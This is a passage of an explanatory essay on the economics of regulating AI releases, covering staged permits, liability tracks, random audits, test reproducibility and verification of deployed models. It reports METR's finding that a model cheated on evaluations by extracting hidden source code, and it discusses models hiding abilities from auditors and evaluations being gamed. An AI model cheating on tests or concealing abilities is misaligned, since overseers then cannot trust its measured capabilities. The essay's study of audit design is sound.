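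The trial produced a lot of information about what Mythos could do. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found about 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Anthropic also scanned 1,000 open-source projects with the model and found 23,019 possible flaws. Security firms reviewed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical, according to Business Today's *Anthropic Project Glasswing*.

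The trial also showed that people could not repair software as fast as Mythos found flaws in it. Some open-source developers reportedly asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings. Only 2,736 of them had reached Anthropic's public disclosure ledger, and only 202 had a fix. Two months later there were 217 fixes, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). These counts must leave out some repairs that partners made to their own products, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

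Glasswing could not show how often the public would misuse the model. Its partners were established organisations defending their own software, so even a perfect record among them would be weak evidence of how criminals would use the model. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute provided more direct evidence of the danger. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks, as HotHardware also reports.

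Anthropic chose both the size of the trial and the condition for ending it. In May, it said it was withholding Mythos from the public because no company, itself included, had developed strong enough safeguards against misuse. The same month, it said it intended to release the model "in the coming weeks", according to TechTarget. In June, it extended the programme beyond the first partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

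None of these accounts mentions a measurable condition for wider release. A regulator could have set one in advance, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on the safeguards. It could also have required software maintainers to fix half of the flaws in the ledger before wider release. They had fixed about 7% by September, so a strict rule like this could have delayed the release for a long time for reasons outside Anthropic's control.

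### A permit for a system that keeps changing

Depp, in *Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 article for the US advocacy group Committee for Justice, objects that no finite test should serve as a permit for a changing system. A model's behaviour depends on users, tools, software updates and other systems that no test can fully cover. He cites the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which outside investigators spent six days on site and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts but reached only preliminary conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents that were sometimes unreliable.

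Depp also worries that customers and jurors might treat a permit as a government guarantee, that federal approval might prevent injured people from suing under state law, and that large companies could afford certification more easily than their smaller rivals. He wants developers to repeat tests after material changes, release products in stages and keep monitoring them, but he doesn't want the government to decide which general-purpose models may enter the market.

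One reply is that approval need not be permanent. Under the two-stage rule, the regulator permits a limited trial without declaring the system safe, and can still order its withdrawal. This is close to the staged release that Depp recommends. The remaining disagreement is about who can stop the release. In the economic models, the developer may want to continue when the regulator would stop, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the developer. The models don't resolve Depp's concern about the cost to small companies.

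For this reply to work, the regulator has to keep testing after approval and treat a substantially changed model as a new one, because the score in a sequential contract measures evidence about one unchanging model. Suppose a model has reached a score of 80 when its developer retrains it, and the new version is dangerous. The new version has up to an 80% chance of reaching the milestone at 100 if it inherits the score, but at most a 1% chance if its score restarts at 1. Restarting after every minor update would make the last milestone almost unreachable, so the regulator has to decide in advance which changes restart the score.

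Withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the model. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a break-in, the victim may never learn that a model helped, let alone which one. A regulator that waits for confirmed incidents may therefore leave a dangerous model on the market for a long time.

### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, pass on copies and train away its refusals. If the regulator later finds the model dangerous, it can stop the developer from distributing more copies but can't recall existing ones.

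Guerreiro and colleagues cover irreversible release as a special case of their model. The regulator can then only allow the release or forbid it, and allows it if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. In the earlier example, the million-user system with a 20% chance of danger was worth a limited trial. If it could not be withdrawn, a full release would lose $200 million on average over the two periods, so the regulator would forbid it.

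Being able to withdraw a system is valuable even when the regulator would allow its full release without that power. Suppose the chance of danger is 9%, so the expected harm is $90 per user per period. A full release then brings an expected $101 million over the two periods if the regulator can withdraw the system after learning whether it is dangerous, and $20 million if it can't.

A developer that wants to publish weights could first run the model on its own servers for a limited set of customers. The regulator would allow publication only at the last milestone. This keeps the early stages reversible, but the hosted trial cannot show what people will do after they remove the safeguards. Testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves before publication, by fine-tuning the model on harmful material. Even then, better tools or more computing power might later bring out abilities that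 the testers missed.

A high entry cost would also deter some developers of safe open models, because they may earn little from giving their weights away.

Hosted models can also cause harm that withdrawal doesn't undo. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat all research as irreversible, on the grounds that people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. If a hosted model gives a user working instructions for a weapon, the user still has them after the model is switched off. For abilities of this kind, a regulator needs strong evidence before allowing even a small trial with outside users.

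## Can menus of rules and random audits make developers report truthfully?

A developer may already have some of the evidence a regulator needs to decide whether to allow a release. If the regulator just asks whether the model is dangerous, and approves it only when the answer is "no", every developer will answer "no". To get truthful answers, the regulator has to make lying worse for the developer than telling the truth. It can offer a menu of rules designed so that developers of safe models choose different rules from developers of dangerous ones. It can also accept developers' claims, audit some of them at random and punish developers whose claims turn out to be false.

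### Two tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 article for the Wall Street Journal, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer writes that a regulator often can't observe a company's costs, motives or daily conduct. He says he works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of legal risk, even though the algorithms chose more on merit than people alone did. He proposes that each AI developer choose between two tracks. On the first, it opens its systems to a certified auditor and gets lighter compliance duties in return. On the second, it keeps its secrets but is strictly liable for harm, meaning it pays for the damage even if it was careful.

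Suppose Track A costs a developer $2 million, plus a $50 million penalty if a deep audit flags its model. The audit flags 10% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, the same rates at which they fail the test in the running example. Track B costs $10 million in compliance, plus an expected liability of $1 million for a safe model and $20 million for a dangerous one.

| Expected cost ($ million) | Track A, penalty of 50 | Track A, penalty of 30 | Track B |
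|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Dangerous model | 37 | 23 | 30 |

With the $50 million penalty, developers of safe models choose Track A and developers of dangerous ones choose Track B, so the regulator learns which models are dangerous. If the penalty is $30 million, everyone chooses Track A and the regulator learns nothing from their choices. The tracks separate the two types of developer at any penalty between $40 million and $90 million. With a $50 million penalty, the audit must also flag more than 56% of dangerous models, or their developers will choose Track A.

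Singh and colleagues apply the *revelation principle* to AI regulation. Under this principle, if a regulator can achieve an outcome with a menu or any other set of rules, it can also achieve it by asking developers for their types, provided that the answers have the right consequences. Here the regulator could ask whether a model is dangerous and put every developer that says "yes" on Track B. Developers would answer truthfully because, as before, a false "no" costs $7 million more than a true "yes".

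### What the regulator can do with the answer

Sorting the developers doesn't make any model safer. A developer with a dangerous model chooses Track B and still releases it if release is worth more than $30 million. The regulator then knows that every model on Track B is dangerous and may want to refuse them all, but developers who expected that would choose Track A. If release were worth $100 million, they would make $63 million on average on Track A and nothing on Track B.

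The regulator therefore has to keep to the terms it announced. It can require extra monitoring on Track B as long as this costs developers less than $7 million, because at a higher cost developers with dangerous models would switch tracks. It also has to collect the penalty from the developers of the 80 safe models that the audit wrongly flags on Track A, just as it has to refuse safe models that fail when a test has an entry cost.

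This kind of menu suits risks that society will accept on some terms. If the regulator would never allow a dangerous model on the market, it can't promise the model's developer a tolerable alternative. The entry costs described earlier then work better, because they only have to deter the developer from entering.

### Who wants relief from liability?

Some proposals offer developers relief from liability in return for accepting oversight. According to the law firm Pillsbury, under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, designated private organisations would have certified AI systems, and certification would have given developers an affirmative defence (a legal argument that can defeat a claim) in some civil cases. The governor approved the final bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the new law as a voluntary framework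 for independent assessments of AI systems.

If a scheme is voluntary, its rewards determine who joins, and liability relief can attract only the developers of dangerous models. Suppose a developer expects to pay $1 million in liability for a safe model and $20 million for a dangerous one. Certification removes all liability, but applying costs $2 million, and 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones would pass. The developer of a safe model would save $0.9 million on average (90% of $1 million), which is less than the cost of applying, so it wouldn't apply. The developer of a dangerous model would save $6 million on average (30% of $20 million), so it would.

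Lighter paperwork is a better reward in this example because it is worth the same to both developers. If certification saved $10 million in compliance costs and did not change liability, the developer of a safe model would expect to save $9 million and the developer of a dangerous one $3 million. If certification cost an amount between those figures, only developers of safe models would seek it. In practice, they may value a legal defence more than the example suggests, because they also have to fight groundless lawsuits.

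### Stricter tests for developers with more doubts

The two tracks work best when developers know whether their models are dangerous, but often a developer only has a better guess than the regulator. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* designs menus for this case, with drug trials as its main example. Neither the regulator nor the company knows whether a product is good, but the company has a private estimate of the chance that the product is bad. The regulator would like to give companies with low estimates a lenient test, which rejects few good products, and companies with high estimates a strict one. If it asked for the estimates, every company would report a low one. It therefore attaches a fee and a reward to each test so that each company prefers the test meant for it.

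Suppose one group of AI developers puts the chance that their models are dangerous at 10%, another group puts it at 40%, and both are right. The menu has two tests:

- The strict test passes 5% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. It costs $15 million, and a developer whose model passes may earn up to $60 million.
- The lenient test passes 30% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. It costs $77 million, and a developer whose model passes may earn up to $120 million.

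| Developer's chance of danger | Expected profit, strict test | Expected profit, lenient test | Choice | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $17.7 million | $23.8 million | Lenient | 3.6% |
| 40% | $7.8 million | $2.2 million | Strict | 5.3% |

A regulator with a 10% limit can approve every model that passes. If it gave everyone the lenient test, 18% of the approved models from the second group would be dangerous. Giving everyone the strict test would lower the first group's pass rate from 84% to 54.5%.

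The menu works because a developer's expected profit falls as the chance that its model is dangerous rises, and it falls faster on the lenient test, where more money depends on the model being safe. The two options are equally profitable at a 26% chance of danger. Developers below 26% choose the lenient test, those between 26% and 64% choose the strict test, and those above 64% don't apply. With more types of developer, the regulator can add more tests. The paper proves that every menu that separates the types corresponds to a falling, convex curve showing each type's expected profit. Each contract is a straight line that touches the curve at the type it is meant for.

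Menus usually cost the designer money, because the better types must be rewarded for not imitating the worse ones. Economists call this reward an *information rent*. In the paper, companies with good odds receive much of their rent as a more lenient test, which the regulator wanted to give them anyway. The extra cost of a menu over a single contract for everyone can therefore be as small as the regulator likes.

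This result depends on the regulator controlling the strictness of the test, the fee and the reward. If passing either test in the example were worth $100 million, the lenient test would have to cost between $28 million and $29.5 million more than the strict one to separate the two groups. With the rewards in the example, the difference can be between $56.4 million and $68.1 million. A regulator can reduce what a developer earns from an AI model by limiting the number of users, but it can't make customers pay more for the model.

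Like an entry cost, the menu fails when developers are overconfident. If developers in the second group believed their models had a 10% chance of being dangerous, they would choose the lenient test, and 18% of their approved models would be dangerous.

### Competing to exceed the minimum

Regulators may also want developers to put in more effort than the rules require. Under a minimum standard, a developer that wants to release its model has no reason to spend more than the minimum. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding a contest:

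1. The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance and a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on compliance and submits its model.
3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the others at random.
4. Developers may release every model that meets the minimum, and the more compliant model in each pair also wins the prize.

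Economists call this an *all-pay auction* because losing developers don't get their spending back. How much a developer spends above the minimum depends on how much it values the prize and what it expects of its rivals. Suppose developers' values for the prize are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible combined value of release and the prize. A developer that values the prize at 0.4 then spends 0.16 more than the minimum, and one that values it at 0.2 spends 0.04 more.

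Bornstein and colleagues report in their abstract that the auction raises compliance rates by 20% and participation by 15%. The 20% is roughly the largest increase in average spending on compliance, compared with a plain minimum standard. It doesn't measure how many more models comply or how much less harm they do. They calculated both figures for hypothetical developers, whose values they drew from two standard probability distributions. The gain in participation disappears when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive to meet.

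One experiment used real models to test the assumption that more spending increases compliance. The researchers trained image classifiers to recognise gender and raised the share of training images from an under-represented racial group from 5% to 50%. A measure of the difference in error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness and one kind of spending.

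The auction assumes that developers privately know how much they value release, and that the regulator can measure compliance accurately. With dangerous models, developers' private information is about risk, which the regulator often can't measure accurately. A contest might still help where a good measure exists, such as resistance to a known set of attacks. But a developer that knows of a danger outside the measure gains nothing by reporting it, and may neglect it to compete for the prize.

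### Auditing a sample of claims

A regulator can let developers state what they know and check some of the statements, instead of designing a menu. Economists call this *costly state verification*. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, trace the idea to a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend. In the standard example, a borrower knows how well its business did, but the lender has to pay someone to inspect the books. The lender has no reason to inspect borrowers that repay in full, so it inspects only those that say they can't. Similarly, an AI regulator can concentrate its audits on developers that claim their models are safe, since few would falsely claim that a model is dangerous.

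Suppose a developer gains *G* by falsely claiming that its model is safe. If an audit exposes the lie, the developer loses that gain and pays a fine *F*. Lying doesn't pay if

audit probability × detection rate ≥ *G* / (*G* + *F*)

If *G* is $100 million and audits detect 70% of the lies they examine, the share of claims that must be audited depends on the fine as follows.

| Fine | Share of claims the regulator must audit |
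|---|---|
| $15 million | No share is enough |
| $43 million | 100% |
| $100 million | 71% |
| $400 million | 29% |
| $900 million | 14% |
| $9.9 billion | 1.4% |

If the fine is $15 million, a developer that lies still expects to make about $20 million, even if the regulator audits every claim. Raising the fine to $900 million means that a developer caught by an audit loses ten times what it gained. Some countries punish on this scale. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of China's export control authority, which fines companies five to ten times their turnover from unlicensed exports.

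Larger fines let a regulator run fewer audits, which are expensive, but they don't reduce the average loss to honest developers if audits make mistakes. Suppose audits wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and the developers of those models lose as much as liars do. With the $900 million fine, an honest developer has a 1.4% chance of losing $1 billion, an average loss of $14.3 million. With the $9.9 billion fine, it has a 0.14% chance of losing $10 billion, so the average loss is the same. The larger fine concentrates the loss on fewer companies, which is worse for any company that a single mistake could bankrupt. Before imposing a fine, a regulator could allow an appeal or order a second, independent audit, but each step adds to the cost.

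### When everyone lies at once

The formula gives an audit rate, but a regulator usually has staff for a fixed number of audits. If more developers claim to be safe, each claim is less likely to be audited.

The same audit budget and fine can sustain either honest reporting or lying. Suppose the regulator in the running example can carry out 120 audits and the fine is $900 million. If the 200 developers with dangerous models admit it, the regulator audits 15% of the remaining 800 claims of safety. This is more than the 14.3% needed to deter lying, so nobody gains by lying. But if all 200 lie, there are 1,000 claims and the regulator audits only 12%. Each of them then gains by lying, so they keep doing it.

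Das and colleagues prove a general version of this. Below a certain audit budget, everyone claiming the most favourable type is an equilibrium (nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), however the regulator allocates its audits. In their model, an audit always detects a lie, whereas the detection rate here is 70%. At that rate, the regulator needs 143 audits to rule out the outcome in which everyone lies, although 115 would be enough if everyone were already honest. It should therefore budget for the number of claims it would receive if everyone lied.

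Auditing slightly too few claims can greatly reduce an agency's net benefit. In one of the paper's examples, half of a population is entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and anyone who falsely claims 2 pays 4 if an audit exposes the lie. People gain nothing by lying once the agency audits 25% of the claims for 2. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the agency's net benefit is about 1.9 per person. At exactly 25%, people have no reason to prefer honesty, and in the worst case the benefit falls to 0.25.

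An AI regulator could fall short in this way by overestimating its auditors. For example, it might audit 15% of claims because it believes audits detect 70% of lies. If they detect only 60%, a developer that lies expects to gain $100 million and lose $90 million, so all 200 developers with dangerous models would lie. The regulator would need to audit more than 16.7% of claims to deter them. A model that hides its abilities from auditors would lower the detection rate.

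Das and colleagues also find that enforcing complete honesty sometimes costs more than it saves. In their simulations, when most people were entitled to the highest payment, the agency did better by letting everyone claim it than by paying for enough audits to prevent false claims. A tax office might accept this trade-off, but it is a poor guide for AI models that could cause great harm, because the harm from approving one may far outweigh the cost of the audits.

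### Developers that cannot pay

Limited liability weakens a fine, whether the law caps the amount or the company has too few assets to pay it. A start-up with $15 million in assets falls in the first row of the table above, no matter how large the legal fine is. If its model is worth $100 million, it can expect to profit from lying about the model however often it is audited.

Limited liability also weakens Track B. Suppose the dangerous model's expected liability of $20 million comes from a 10% chance of causing $200 million in damage. A company with $50 million that spends $10 million on compliance has only $40 million left to pay damages. Its expected liability falls to $4 million, so Track B costs it $14 million instead of $30 million. Track A would cost it about $36 million, so it still chooses Track B and thereby reveals that the model is dangerous. But it would now release the model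 even for a profit smaller than the expected harm, most of which the victims would bear.

The regulator could require the company to post a bond or buy insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to investigate the model, although it may know even less about the risk than the developer does. As described earlier, small companies with safe models may be unable to raise the money for a bond.

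Another remedy is to make honesty more rewarding. The formula assumes that a developer that admits the danger gets nothing. Suppose it could instead run a closely supervised trial worth *H*. Lying would then gain it only *G* − *H*, and the condition becomes

audit probability × detection rate ≥ (*G* − *H*) / (*G* + *F*)

If the trial is worth $40 million, the start-up that can pay only $15 million has a reason to be honest once the regulator audits 75% of claims. Without the trial, no audit rate would be enough. For this to work, the trial has to be worth at least about $20 million and be safe enough that the regulator would allow it even for a model known to be dangerous.

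### Future dealings in place of fines

Companies that deal repeatedly with the same regulator can lose favourable treatment later, as well as money. Dai and colleagues study a planner that can't charge or fine anyone. In each round, it awards a single resource, such as computing time within a non-profit organisation, and wants to give it to the person who values it most. It doesn't know in advance how much people tend to value the resource. After each award, it can pay to audit the winner's claim, but it can't take the resource back and can only treat the winner differently in later rounds.

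Dai and colleagues design a mechanism in which the planner needs few audits. The total loss from misplaced awards stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of that number. Participants can object when the planner's estimate of how often they should win is wrong. The results extend to audits with random errors and to audits whose results participants can distort.

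A simpler example helps explain why so few audits are needed. Suppose a lie gains 1, and anyone caught lying in an audit loses all later rounds, each worth 1. When *n* later rounds are at stake, the planner only has to audit a claim with probability 1/*n*. This adds up to about 5 audits on average over 100 rounds, and about 7.5 over 1,000. Audits become more frequent towards the end, and in the last round they no longer deter anyone because there is nothing left to lose.

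Large AI developers release new models often, so losing access to quick approval could hurt them for years. But that threat is weaker for a company that is close to its last round, either because it will fail unless its current model succeeds or because it expects that model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals. The mechanism also limits the total loss over many rounds in which the stakes are similar. With AI, a single false claim about a very dangerous model could do more harm than all the others combined, and excluding the developer afterwards would not undo it.

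### Claims that a developer can know to be false

Menus and fines can't reveal information that developers don't have. A developer that knows no more than anyone else puts the chance of danger at 20%, and expects to pay $13 million on Track A and $14.8 million on Track B. All such developers choose Track A, so the regulator learns only that each puts the chance below 36%, where the two tracks have the same expected cost. As with an entry cost, these developers have some reason to investigate before choosing, because knowing the truth would cut their expected cost to $11.6 million.

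Audits of claims have a similar weakness. Suppose the fine is $900 million, the regulator audits 15% of claims, and a developer's model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The developer expects to lose $21 million and gain $100 million by claiming that the model is safe, so it makes the claim, and 20% of the models behind such claims are dangerous. If the regulator fines every developer whose claim turns out to be wrong, it punishes honest mistakes, but it also gives developers a reason to check first. If it fines only deliberate lies, it has to prove what the developer knew, and a developer is least likely to be fined if it never checks.

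The regulator can avoid some of this by asking about facts the developer must know, such as which tests it ran, for how long, on which version of the model and with what results. If a developer tested a model for two days but claims two weeks, an auditor can detect the lie from its computing logs. The formula for fines then applies even when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. The answers give the regulator evidence about the danger, though they don't settle the question. They can also help when the two sides disagree about the risk, because both can accept the same record of what happened.

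## Can a check be repeatable without being easy to prepare for?

A record of a developer's tests is of little use unless testers who repeat a test get about the same result and other testers can reproduce it from the record. The model that people use should also be the one the testers examined, without later changes.

Publishing the whole test makes it easy to reproduce, but developers can then prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be protected against gaming, and to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. These aims only partly conflict, because a regulator can publish some parts of a test and keep others private.

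### What the record has to contain

| What to fix | To repeat the test | For another tester to reproduce it | To connect it with the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Keep the exact weights | Give access to the same weights | Compare the deployed weights with the tested ones |
| Safeguards | Record the filters and default instructions | Supply the same set-up, including any version that doesn't refuse | Check that users get the same filters and instructions |
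| Tools | Save the software environment | Share the environment and the prompts | List the tools that the deployed model can use |
| Effort | Fix the tokens, time and number of attempts | Describe how the testers improved their prompts | Check whether users can spend more |
| Scoring rule | Define success, failure and cheating in advance | Share the grading method and the disputed transcripts | Score incidents in real use by the same rule |
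| Number of runs | Set it in advance | Report every run, including discarded ones | After an update, do enough runs to detect a change |

The scoring rule can matter more than anything else in the table. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same set of runs.

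| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discarded those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A regulator that refused models with an estimated time horizon above 40 hours would approve this one under the first rule and refuse it under the other two. None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

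METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could get different figures even with the same scoring rule. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on long-term trends and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so nobody could reproduce that judgement from METR's runs alone.

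A regulator should choose the scoring rule and any trigger for further testing before the test. If the model finds a loophole, the testers can close it and rerun the affected tasks, keeping the original results in the record.

### Two versions with one name

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Project Glasswing. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

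The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts give a very rough estimate. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison of the two results is better. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

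The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence that it was more capable, since the first version had never completed that attack. But AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60% on a single test. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 4.2 billion tokens per version. AISI could learn more from the same runs by counting the steps completed in each attempt, since an attempt that fails at step 31 is stronger evidence of danger than one that fails at step 3.

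The two versions shared a name, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners received the newer one. Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version from a much stronger one that went to participants in Project Glasswing. Anyone who relied on AISI's first report would therefore have had results for a weaker model than the one in use.

AISI also had to choose between comparability and realism. In its shorter hacking tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, even though a low limit understates their ability. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. A regulator that wants to follow a trend and judge danger needs two tests, one with a fixed token limit and one that measures the model's full ability.

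### When a result expires

AISI concludes from the two versions that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A past test result can therefore become misleading while the product keeps its name. In the running example, a model that passed the test had a 7.7% chance of being dangerous. If each update has a 2% chance of making a safe model dangerous, that chance rises to about 25% after ten updates without a retest.

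Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Slow-changing matters such as a company's safety culture would get periodic deep reviews. A major release or serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would check the live service for changes.

The regulator doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. New weights can alter any ability, so testers should run the full set of tests, or at least a short version followed by the full set if the results have changed. If a developer adds a new filter, testers should try new attacks on the safeguards. If a developer gives users a larger token budget or new tools, testers should repeat the tests of long tasks. The regulator can apply these rules only if it finds out that something has changed.

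### Showing which model is running

A developer can compute a *cryptographic hash* of a model's weights, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed. Publishing the hash before a test commits the developer to one version without revealing the weights. An auditor can later hash the stored file and compare the result with the published hash. But a match doesn't show that the developer's servers are using that file.

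A developer can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that an answer came from the weights that match a published hash, without revealing the weights. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that such methods typically need the developer's active cooperation and may require a lot of extra computation.

Secure hardware is another option. A *trusted execution environment* isolates a program from the owner of the machine and issues a signed statement of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) used this method to run three safety benchmarks on a small open model. The signed statement covered the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data, so an outsider could check all three. The isolated part of the machine had no graphics processors, which made the test 100 times slower and 21.7 times as expensive. According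 to the paper, larger machines should reduce the overhead by a factor of two to five. Outsiders also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

That delay may be acceptable for an occasional test, but a service that took 100 times as long to answer would lose its customers. To check a live service, auditors can statistically compare its answers with those of the model the company says it runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues did this for companies that serve Meta's open Llama models, and found that a third of the services deviated from the reference weights. Some of the deviations may have been innocent, because companies often *quantise* a model (store its weights less precisely to save money) and choose different settings for how randomly it picks words.

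*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such choices from fraud. Its method is for a service that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model:

1. The auditor sends 200 requests and runs its own copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
2. It adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different randomness setting.
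3. It counts the answers that are still very surprising, and flags the service if there are more than an honest service would be likely to produce.

One audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 apparently honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a service swapped 10% of its answers, the method detected the swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

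In one of the others, it never detected when 10% of the answers came from an older release of the same model on the developer's own platform, even after 400 requests with ordinary user settings. Smaller changes are also hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that no method it tried could reliably detect versions of two models quantised to 8 bits per weight. Its own method was the best at detecting hidden instructions designed to break a model's safeguards.

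A regulator should treat an alarm as a reason to look further. If it audited the service with the 6.9% false-alarm rate every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 58%, assuming independent errors. A clean result is also only limited evidence that a model is safe. If a developer retrained a model to help with one kind of weapon and changed nothing else, its answers to ordinary requests might stay the same.

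The main obstacle for frontier models is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which most leading developers keep private. A developer could deposit the tested version on a secure server, where the regulator could query it and compare its answers with those of the live service. Penalties could also depend on the comparison. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* cites work by Velasevic and colleagues, who design contracts against secret downgrades using statistical tests that remain valid whenever testing stops.

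### Preparing for a known test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a repeatable test by cheating. Their software recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive, and turned the emission controls fully on. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same passing result, but researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

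Companies can also learn what a test contains by watching the tester. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements before the regulators could find them.

Tests should not always be secret, however, as the economist Edward Lazear showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). If the police keep secret where they will look for speeding drivers, people slow down everywhere, or nowhere if the expected fine is too small to deter them. If the police announce their positions, people at least slow down there, though they speed elsewhere.

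The same reasoning applies to a developer that knows of ten risks in its model and can fix each for $1 million. The regulator can afford to test for only three, and each test finds its risk if the developer hasn't fixed it. If the regulator names the three in advance, the developer fixes those as long as the fine for each is more than $1 million, and leaves the other seven. If the regulator chooses three at random and keeps them secret, each risk has a 30% chance of being tested. With a fine of $5 million, leaving a risk unfixed costs the developer $1.5 million on average, so it fixes all ten. With a fine of $2 million, the average cost is only $0.6 million, so the developer fixes none.

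Keeping the test topics secret works better for developers that can pay large fines. For a start-up protected by limited liability, the regulator may achieve more by announcing what it will test. Announcing the topics also helps when nobody knows the risk, because developers then know where to look.

Secrecy can also make companies too cautious. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, studies this in banking, where regulators use models to estimate how banks would cope with a crisis. Banks that know a regulator's model can choose investments whose risk the model underestimates, but those that don't may avoid investments that would be good for society, for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, but it may still do better to reveal something about the model, for example if a failing bank would do little damage.

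An AI developer that fears a secret biology test might make its model refuse ordinary homework questions. But wrongly passing a dangerous model could do far more harm than such refusals, so the case for secrecy is stronger for catastrophic risks than for minor ones. In Lazear's example, developers respond to an announced test by fixing the risk itself. But a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model on those alone, which is a reason to publish the topics and the standard but not the questions.

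### Can clever questions outwit a flexible model?

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a setting in which a company can replace its model after the audit. The new model has to give the same answers to the questions the auditor asked, because the auditor could ask them again. They prove that if the model can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing a limited number of questions constrains this manipulation better than random sampling, even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

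Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans for 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The auditor checks 100 of each and finds that the model approves half of both groups. The bank then switches to a model that gives the same 200 answers but approves all the other men and refuses all the other women, so it now approves 95% of men and 5% of women. Choosing a different 100 men and 100 women would not have helped, because the auditor can't infer anything about a fully flexible model's other answers from the ones it has checked. If the bank could use only a simple income cut-off, the auditor could find roughly where it was with a few well-chosen questions.

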